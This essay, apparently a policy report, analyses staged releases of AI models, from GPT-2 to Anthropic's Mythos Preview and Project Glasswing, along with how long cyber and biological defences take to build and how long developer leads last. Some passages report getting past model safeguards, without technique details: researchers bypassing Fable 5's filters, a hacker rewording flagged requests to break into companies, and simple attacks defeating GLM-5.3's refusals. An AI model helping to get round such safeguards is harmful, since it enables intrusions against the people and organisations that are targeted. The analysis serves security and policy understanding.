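GPT-2 was a text generator that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, but published only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld the full model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

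OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model. It expected that holding back the larger versions would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models would mean. It called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. In May, it began releasing larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Version OpenAI published | What others had done |
|---|---|---|
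| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | University of Washington and Allen Institute researchers had built a similar model, GROVER, and also kept back the largest versions |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Two students had published a full-size replica, and other developers had released larger models |

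Nobody published a full-size copy of GPT-2 for six months. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish one but decided against it after talking to other researchers, according to OpenAI's own report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

The replica came in August from two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted GROVER's code and collected their own training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most of the tests they ran, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

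From then on, OpenAI was withholding only its own version of a model that anyone could download. It hadn't known how much time it would have before that happened, because it was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in replicating the model.

### What did OpenAI learn in nine months?

OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research institutions, including Cornell University, which studied whether people believed the model's writing. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The full model was roughly twice the size of the 774-million-parameter version but scored only 0.19 points higher. OpenAI took this as a reason to publish the full model, since a version nearly as convincing was already public.

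Other results were less comforting. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 articles. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

Detecting the model's text was also hard. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because most online text in 2019 came from people. In a million human posts, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 50,000, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

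OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but hardly any explicit plans and no sign that anyone had started building tools to do it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled attackers were not as immediate a threat as OpenAI had thought, but they couldn't rule out that governments or sophisticated criminal groups were secretly working on ways to misuse the model.

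Researchers disagreed about whether this was necessary. Six months after the announcement, MIT Technology Review reported that some called OpenAI's decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The forum results partly support the critics, because the feared wave of fake text had not arrived by November. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in February. Publishing the smaller versions first let it find out without giving up much, and change its plans if people started misusing them.

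The extra time produced more knowledge than protection. By November, no detector was good enough to use alone, and OpenAI had made the public at most modestly more careful about what it read.

### Mythos Preview, April to November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as increasingly large versions that anyone could download. Anthropic instead gave the full-strength Mythos Preview to a chosen group of users. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models.

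The restriction was meant to give selected organisations time to find and fix flaws in important software with the model, and to give Anthropic time to build safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model from its Opus series.

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its 11 outside launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware companies Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the security and networking firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

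| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Glasswing, with some partners already several weeks into using Mythos Preview |
| Late April | The White House opposes adding about 70 companies |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from both new models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
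| June 26 | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 to July 1 | The government lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| August 21 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |
| November 30 | Verified American public-sector defenders can use Mythos 5.2 in a government cloud |

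The American government has both used Anthropic's models and restricted their use. In February, President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over military use. By mid-April, some agencies were asking for its new model, Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* lists the National Security Agency among the roughly 50 organisations that had the model later that month.

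The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House objected to adding 70 companies because it was worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them without slowing down the government's own use. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About five weeks later, after more talks with the government, Anthropic announced an expansion twice as large.

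When Anthropic announced that expansion in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it also said that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added.

It managed this partly by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a request looks risky, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those requests were harmless. So the public got most of the new model's abilities, but not the hacking ability that had caused the delay.

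### Why did the government intervene?

The June 12 order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find some software flaws. The order covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for all users.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison is the right one, because restricting a model doesn't protect anyone from an ability that other available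 models already have.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was intended for. Over 100 American companies and agencies got it back first, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's international partners were still waiting when the controls ended four days later.

### How much of a head start did each group get?

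When a model as strong as Mythos Preview became generally available depends on what counts as available. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April and matched Mythos Preview on easier hacking tests. Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks after Glasswing's announcement, but with its hacking skills blocked. The first open-weight model comparable at attacking simulated networks was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4.

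Counting back from that date gives each group's head start.

| Group | Access announced | Head start over Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | April 7 | 211 days |
| The next 150 or so organisations | June 2 | 155 days at most |
| Businesses that had Mythos 5 scan their code | August 21 | 75 days |
| Professionals who applied under the October programme | October 6 | 29 days at most |
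| Public-sector defenders in the government cloud | November 30 | None |

These figures are rough because some organisations in the later groups had earlier access through another route, and the later groups also got stronger models than the one Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with. The head start may have been longer for writing exploits, since no open-weight model had been shown to match Mythos Preview at that task by November.

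Even so, only the first partners, about 50 organisations, had a seven-month head start. Organisations that waited for the October programme had less than a month, so the seven-month figure does not apply to defenders as a whole.

### Do defenders gain from going first?

The argument for giving defenders access first is that attackers and defenders would both use such a model to find software flaws. A flaw that a company fixes in May is no use to an attacker who gets a similar model in November, at least on computers that have installed the fix. The benefit therefore depends on how quickly people can fix flaws. Anthropic reported that finding flaws had become much easier and that the bottleneck was now the human work of checking, reporting and patching them.

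More defenders can do more of that work, but every additional organisation is also another place where the model could get out. Solaiman and colleagues noticed this trade-off with GPT-2. If each of n organisations has a 1% chance of a leak (an invented figure), and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 40% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200.

Unauthorized access to a model is easier to contain than a leak of its weights. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic investigated, and could in principle close the accounts involved because the model ran on systems it could control. When Stability AI staged the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, it first let people use the model online and planned to publish the weights afterward. *The Gradient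 of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. The leak permanently ended the staged release.

### What about everyone who was left out?

Glasswing's first members were mostly very large companies. Small firms, most open-source maintainers and most of the world outside the United States had to wait, although attackers can target them too.

Anthropic replies that these organisations benefit indirectly. It chose partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, small firms that use the software only need to install the update. Open-source maintainers could also apply for access, and in August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic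 will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

This is a good reply for widely used software, but it doesn't help a hospital that relies on a custom-built program, because no Glasswing partner will look for flaws in it. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, and by then it had admitted or announced about 200 participants.

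The August arrangement was a useful compromise. Customers could see what Mythos 5 found in their own code but could not give it other instructions, which made the model harder to use against somebody else. Anthropic could perhaps have served many more organisations this way from the start, though it would still have needed to check that customers owned the code they submitted.

Price was a smaller barrier by the end of the year. The first partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the model's November successor, about two thirds less.

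Anthropic invited partners from more than 15 countries on June 2, but ten days later the American government cut off foreign users' access to the newest models. A company or hospital abroad can't plan its defences around access that another government may suddenly withdraw.

A neutral body could choose members more fairly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors needn't fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. In 2026, though, Anthropic chose the members, and the White House sometimes objected.

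### Did other models make the restriction pointless?

Withholding a model achieves less once a rival releases an equivalent one. In 2019, other developers published larger models before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give future developers a complete example of a staged release.

Uren argued in June 2026 that open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos moot. The main comparison behind that argument tested Kimi 2.5 against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, all older and weaker than Mythos Preview. Kimi was still worse than the other two at finding and exploiting flaws, the skill that led Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back.

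Uren makes a stronger point with the case of a young hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave only vague instructions and claimed to have permission for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models' safeguards flagged just ten requests, and the hacker got those requests through by rewording them. By June, someone could do the same with an open-weight model running at home.

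Holding back Mythos Preview did nothing to prevent break-ins like these. It could still delay attacks that depend on unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, which are harder to find and can affect far more people at once. Uren advises governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. That is a reason to give defenders such a model early, but also not to expect the restriction to last.

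A closed rival model with working safeguards also leaves the evaluation window open, so defenders can continue their work. Rivals' safeguards therefore matter as much as the leader's, and the hacker in Addis Ababa shows how weak rivals' safeguards can be.

### Does publicity speed up imitation?

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release tells everyone that the capability exists. The announcement about GPT-2 probably prompted some imitation. Gokaslan and colleagues set out to copy the full model because OpenAI hadn't released it, and wanted to show that the delay depended on the model being hard to copy, which it wasn't. They also argued that publishing their copy would help people build better detectors. OpenAI had already tried to help with detection in May by publishing a large collection of GPT-2's output, which researchers could use without the full model.

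Publicity also attracted less skilled people. OpenAI found people discussing misuse online and believed that news coverage had prompted most of the discussion. But these people showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

It is harder to say whether publicity helped Mythos Preview's rivals. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which every major developer was already trying to improve for commercial reasons. Learning what Mythos Preview could do may have led rivals to train their models more on hacking, but it didn't show them how to build the model. By contrast, OpenAI had published a technical paper on GPT-2, which gave people who wanted to copy it much more information.

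Keeping Mythos Preview completely secret would have been difficult with over 50 organisations using it. Secrecy would also have given companies outside the programme no warning that they would soon need to install many more patches. The announcement probably did more good than harm, though nobody can measure how much sooner rivals caught up because of it.

Anthropic was also accused of exaggerating, as OpenAI had been. Frightening claims about a model can be good advertising, and the two companies were competing closely. But the outside evidence was better this time, because AISI had tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

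### When does staging buy useful time?

Staging is most useful when the people with early access have a specific job to do. Software companies could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. With GPT-2, researchers could measure how convincing the text was, but nobody could make the public less willing to believe it. A staged release can still be worthwhile then if the developer is unsure how dangerous the model is and will let the findings affect the next stage.

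The job also has to be finished before followers catch up, which is hard to plan because nobody knows how long they will take. OpenAI had about six months before a replica of the full model appeared. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Five months later, Moonshot published one that was comparable at network attacks, so a cautious plan would have assumed less than six months.

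During that time, the developer has to keep control of the model. A leak is easier to contain if the developer runs the model on its own service, as Anthropic did, than if it hands out copies, as OpenAI did with some GPT-2 partners under a legal agreement. But running the model on its own service doesn't protect the developer against theft of the weights.

Access also has to widen early enough for the later groups to use it. The first Glasswing partners had months to work on their software, but many smaller organisations got access only weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, or after it. A developer could deal with this by setting each group's dates and entry requirements at the start and agreeing with the government in advance on what would justify an interruption. Smaller organisations could then have staff ready to act on the first results.

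## How long do defences take to put in place?

Developers have added filters, monitoring and account checks to a single model within weeks or months. Defences in the wider world take from a few weeks to several years. A software company can fix its own products well within a lead of four to seven months. Industrial plants and volunteer-run software projects often can't, and most defences against biological attack take longer than any recent AI lead.

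### Defences inside the model

Anthropic released Fable 5 with new filters nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks to strengthen its controls. According to Baptista and Chen, the controls involved screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

A developer can move this fast because it needs nobody else's cooperation. But the controls protect people only from misuse of that one model. If Anthropic's filters block a criminal, the criminal can try another model with the same skill.

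People who download GLM-5.3 can leave out the screening and monitoring. The refusal training remains, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested.

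OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these permanent checks with Z.ai's temporary ones. Permanent checks are more useful, though they too lose much of their value once an equally capable model is free to download.

Defences outside the AI model work whichever model an attacker uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines adaptation as reducing the harm a capability does, taking as given that it exists and who has it. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing fake emails and steal a company's secrets. The company can keep its staff's contact details private, train staff to recognise fake emails, and plant false documents so that stolen files are worth less.

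### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Someone has to find a software flaw, check that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix, ship it in an update, and install the update on every affected computer. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

| Step | How long it has taken |
|---|---|
| Finding | Most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws in a month |
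| Verifying and reporting | Over four years to clear Anthropic's open-source backlog at its 2026 pace |
| Fixing | Two weeks on average for serious flaws, but over five months for many open-source flaws |
| Shipping | 18 days for one Firefox update, and about a week under newer schedules |
| Installing | 7 to 11 days on managed Windows computers, and often three months or more in industry |
| Publishing details | Usually 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix |

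In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Flaws became so easy to find that the bottleneck shifted to verifying, reporting and fixing them. Six outside security firms work for Anthropic to reproduce many of the flaws it finds in open-source software and reassess their severity before anyone reports them. This protects maintainers, who were already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports. Some maintainers asked for findings without this check, and by May Anthropic had reported 1,129 flaws this way. Some also asked Anthropic to slow down to give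 them more time to write fixes.

The two-week average for fixing a serious flaw is probably too low because it leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed yet. As of May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and the slowest cases were still open.

Users can't install a fix until it ships. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) reports that Mozilla took 18 days after issuing a fix to release the version of Firefox that contained it. Firefox and Google's Chrome have since moved to weekly updates.

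Patches take longest to install on computers that can't easily be taken offline. In a company that manages its Windows computers centrally, a patch typically reaches 90% of them in seven days, and the company forces a restart on day 11, according to SecurityWeek. But Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that security teams often have to first test that a patch won't crash their systems, and that many fixes require downtime.

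Power stations and water plants can put off installing patches for months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial systems. Only 15% applied patches at least monthly, and in most sectors operators did so quarterly or less often. Nearly half said they had too few skilled staff, and nearly half worried about downtime. Some plants run equipment so old that its maker no longer writes patches for it, so having more time would not help them patch it.

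A fast organisation could therefore fix a serious flaw in two weeks, ship the update a week later and have it running everywhere 11 days after that, for a total of 32 days. If an open-source fix takes more than five months and an industrial operator then waits up to three months for its next quarterly update, the total is about eight months. That is longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models have usually needed to catch up in hacking, and it doesn't include the time it takes someone to verify and report the flaw.

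### Can attackers use the fixes?

Attackers can see from a published fix where the flaw was, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Security researchers call the period between a fix's release and its installation the *patch gap*. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

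AI makes the patch gap, the time between publishing a fix and shipping it to users, more dangerous. In Firefox tests that Ament and colleagues reported in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned published but unshipped fixes into working exploits in less than two days each time, so weekly updates may be too slow. Similar attempts against Chrome failed, though the researchers caution that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

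Firefox's code is public, which makes a fix easier to study. Keeping code private may not help for long, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could also build exploits from Windows patches without the source code. It finished all of the exploits before any of the managed computers would have received the update.

A lead of several months gives defenders time to fix old flaws, but it can't protect them from this kind of attack after followers catch up. By then, attackers can use each new fix to work out an attack, and defenders have days or hours to install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Open-source projects will find it hard to keep fixes private, since they usually work in public.

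IAPS reports that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The fall is probably real, but the numbers may exaggerate it. Attackers have had years to exploit flaws disclosed in 2018, while the 2026 average will rise if flaws disclosed this year are first exploited much later.

### How much has Glasswing fixed?

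Outsiders can't measure most of Glasswing's results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw it found in its own software, the flaw never appears in Anthropic's public figures. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the number of verified flaws at 129,000 or more in October, but that count doesn't show how many have been fixed.

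The public figures cover open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The May figures for reports and fixes come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
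| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic was reporting about 650 flaws a month while maintainers were fixing about 100, so the number waiting for a fix tripled. Another 33,000 possible flaws had not reached maintainers. Reporting them all at 650 a month would take more than four years, although some will be false alarms or too minor to matter.

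In May, Anthropic explained the low number of fixes partly by saying that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days. By November, that explanation no longer applied to the 1,596 flaws it had reported by May 22. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those flaws, 967 of the flaws in that group (61%) still had no known fix.

Anthropic may have missed some fixes, since maintainers don't always announce them. Some reports were wrong, and 3,225 of the 5,087 had gone to maintainers without an outside check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. It also noted that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

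VulnCheck, a security company, also counted far fewer fixes. It found 217 in the public ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, with only 15 new ones since September. But the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. The ledger may be out of date, because Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk. KIberblick compared the two and concluded that some of VulnCheck's criticism is valid, while some depends on an interpretation that Anthropic's numbers don't support.

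Many of the flaws are less serious than Claude rated them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious. The backlog therefore contains fewer urgent flaws than its size suggests, but someone still has to read each report to determine whether it is urgent.

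The security expert Bruce Schneier was more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but this also prevents outsiders from judging most of the findings until months later.

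Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers fixed about three a day from Anthropic's reports between May and November. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects usually relying on volunteers for fixes, though the flaws may not have been equally hard to fix. More money and staff for open-source projects would probably help more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

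In late September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano and colleagues judged that similarly capable models had arrived, including GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 still scored somewhat below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, but it could already write exploits. So maintainers may have had until late August to fix flaws before attackers had a useful open-weight model. By then, maintainers had fixed roughly 400 of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software.

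VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. That is encouraging, though the catalogue can't include flaws that are still waiting for disclosure.

### Biological defences

Most biological defences need laboratories, factories or new laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screening DNA orders among the ways society can prepare, but describes such efforts in general as "uneven and largely untested". The durations below come from American rules and the response to COVID-19.

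| Defence | Start and end points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | From a presidential order to the date its rules were due to apply | 18 months |
| Detecting outbreaks | From the launch of the American wastewater monitoring network to its first 400 or so sites | 17 months |
| Developing a vaccine | From the virus's genetic sequence to the first approval of a fully tested vaccine | 11 months |
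| Vaccinating people | From that approval until more than half the world had received a dose | About a year |

All of these took longer than the nine months that open-weight models needed to match o3. That was the longest lag among the recent closed models on Epoch AI's index.

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since about 2009, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. In October 2023 President Biden ordered rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. The government published the rules six months later, and they were due to apply from late April 2025. In early May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, and the deadline passed without new rules.

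Even without that reversal, the rules would have taken 18 months to come into force, and they covered only federally funded buyers in one country.

Detection can start sooner if the equipment is already in place. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched its national wastewater network in September 2020, and by February 2022 the network had more than 400 sites. These sites were looking for a known virus. Detecting an unfamiliar pathogen is harder, because laboratories have to sequence whatever is in a sample without knowing what to look for.

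Vaccines are the best example of a defence that AI would struggle to speed up enough. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and the British regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on December 2. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. The speed of the COVID-19 vaccine relied on years of earlier research into similar viruses and the new type of vaccine.

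Designing the vaccine took almost none of that time. The American company Moderna settled the design of its own vaccine within two days of seeing the sequence. An AI model doing the same work in a second would have saved at most two days, and testing and manufacturing would still have taken most of the year. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's population had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, but only about one in ten people in low-income countries had.

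In 2021, the G7 governments backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. A hundred days would fit inside a four-month lead, but nobody has yet met this goal for a new virus, and it doesn't include the time to vaccinate everyone.

Protective equipment is faster to make than a vaccine. 3M doubled its production of N95 respirators in about two months in early 2020, partly because it had kept spare capacity after an earlier outbreak. But the US government had handed out tens of millions of respirators from its emergency stockpile in 2009, and when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later, it still had not spent the money to replace most of them.

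### Using the lag to adapt

Most of these defences take too long to put in place if work starts only when a dangerous model appears. This is a good reason to start earlier. Toner proposes an "adaptation buffer", a period that begins with the first clear forecast of a capability. Toner thinks governments should use this period to build defences rather than try to contain the capability forever.

The argument against permanent restriction is that copying a capability gets cheaper over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models people and groups who weigh what a capability is worth to them against what it costs to get. As the cost falls, more of them decide it is worth getting, so a restriction has to stop more of them. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a big enough garden would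 need watching.

Toner still supports limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar argument about open-weight models, calling the present a "narrow window" in which societies can prepare while the threats are still fairly limited.

In biology, the buffer may already have been much longer than the lag between models. By April 2025, OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner, writing that month, took this as a clear forecast, so the buffer for that capability had begun. By December 2026, it had lasted 20 months, longer than any of the first three defences in the table took to put in place.

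That forecast may have been early, since the laboratory trial with 153 novices found little benefit from models available a few months later. An early forecast is much better than a late one, because DNA screening and outbreak detection are useful even if AI-assisted attacks never come. But a forecast helps only if governments act on it, and the American screening rules, which Toner had held up as an example, suffered a setback within weeks.

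### Will anyone act in time?

One objection to relying on adaptation is that people often wait to act until they can see the harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The paper says known defences may go unused because the people who need to act don't know about them, no institution has the money or authority to organise them, or countries fail to coordinate. It also predicts that harm from AI will be harder to trace than harm from smoking, because the causes are less direct.

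Defenders sometimes act early, though. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread widely. Glasswing's partners also began fixing software before any attacker was known to have a comparable model. It probably helped that Mythos Preview had found specific flaws in their own products. A health ministry told that a model might one day help someone make a virus gets a much vaguer warning, and has to spend money preparing for something that may never happen.

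A second objection is that the next dangerous capability may arrive before defenders have dealt with the last one. As a made-up example, suppose a new capability appears every four months and the same team needs six months to prepare for each. After two years, six capabilities have appeared and the team has prepared for four. After four years it is four behind, and the backlog keeps growing unless the team expands or works faster. Open-source maintainers were already falling behind in 2026, receiving more than six reports from Anthropic for every one they fixed.

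Defences that take a long time to build also have to work against more capable models than today's, because models improve in the meantime. IAPS cites a British government estimate that AI hacking capabilities are doubling every four months. At that pace, which may change, a defence that takes a year to put in place would face attackers with eight times the capability that existed when work on it began.

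Toner accepts much of this, and doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without any new release. Toner still thinks adaptation is the better strategy, because restrictions on access would also be hard to make work in such a world. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

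Defenders can reduce the problem by choosing measures that don't have to be repeated for every new capability. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, good record-keeping and extra login checks, because they improve security without depending on any one patch. IAPS suggests rewriting important open-source software in programming languages that prevent common mistakes. In biology, a good respirator works against many airborne pathogens, and Toner suggests funding antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

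A company can turn on extra login checks in weeks. Rewriting a large program or developing a broad antiviral drug takes years, so a government that wants either has to start before a model makes the need obvious.

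## Can a leading developer spend its lead on safety and stay ahead?

A leading developer can make time for safety work by slowing or pausing its own development, but the time it gains may be shorter or longer than its lead. If it stops while six months ahead, a rival might need anywhere from about four months to a year to catch up, depending on how the rival has been keeping pace. The leader also loses much of its advantage long before the rival catches up.

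### How long does it take to catch a leader that stops?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan separates three measures of a lead. The *capability gap* is the score gap. The *calendar lag* is the running lag, or how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A leader that wants to pause needs to know the third measure, the *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today.

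In the paper's model, a follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In the simplest version, where its own research moves at a steady speed,

**Follower's progress per month** = a + δG

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops,

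**Catch-up time** = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader stops advancing when it is 24 points ahead. Until then, both developers were gaining 4 points a month, so the calendar lag is six months. The follower gets 1 of its 4 points from its own research and the other 3 from diffusion, which closes an eighth of the gap each month.

| Months since the leader stopped | Capability gap | Follower's progress per month | Calendar lag | Catch-up time left |
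|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 4.0 | 6.0 months | 11.1 months |
| 3 | 14 | 2.7 | 6.5 months | 8.1 months |
| 6 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 9.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 11.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 11.1 months | 0 |

The follower slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to learn from the leader, so the lead lasts almost twice as long as you would expect from the calendar lag. But after a six-month pause, the leader has lost 70% of its lead. If it resumes work then, it will be a while before it can pause that long again and stay ahead.

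The calendar lag rises throughout the pause because the time since the leader passed the follower's level keeps increasing. Someone tracking only the lag would think the lead was growing until the follower caught up.

Slowing down is less risky than stopping. If the leader in this example continues at half speed, 2 points a month, the gap shrinks toward 8 points but never closes. With an 8-point lead, the leader could stop for only about five and a half months before the follower caught up. If the leader goes slower than 1 point a month, the follower can eventually overtake it through its own research alone.

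### Where does the 12-month figure come from?
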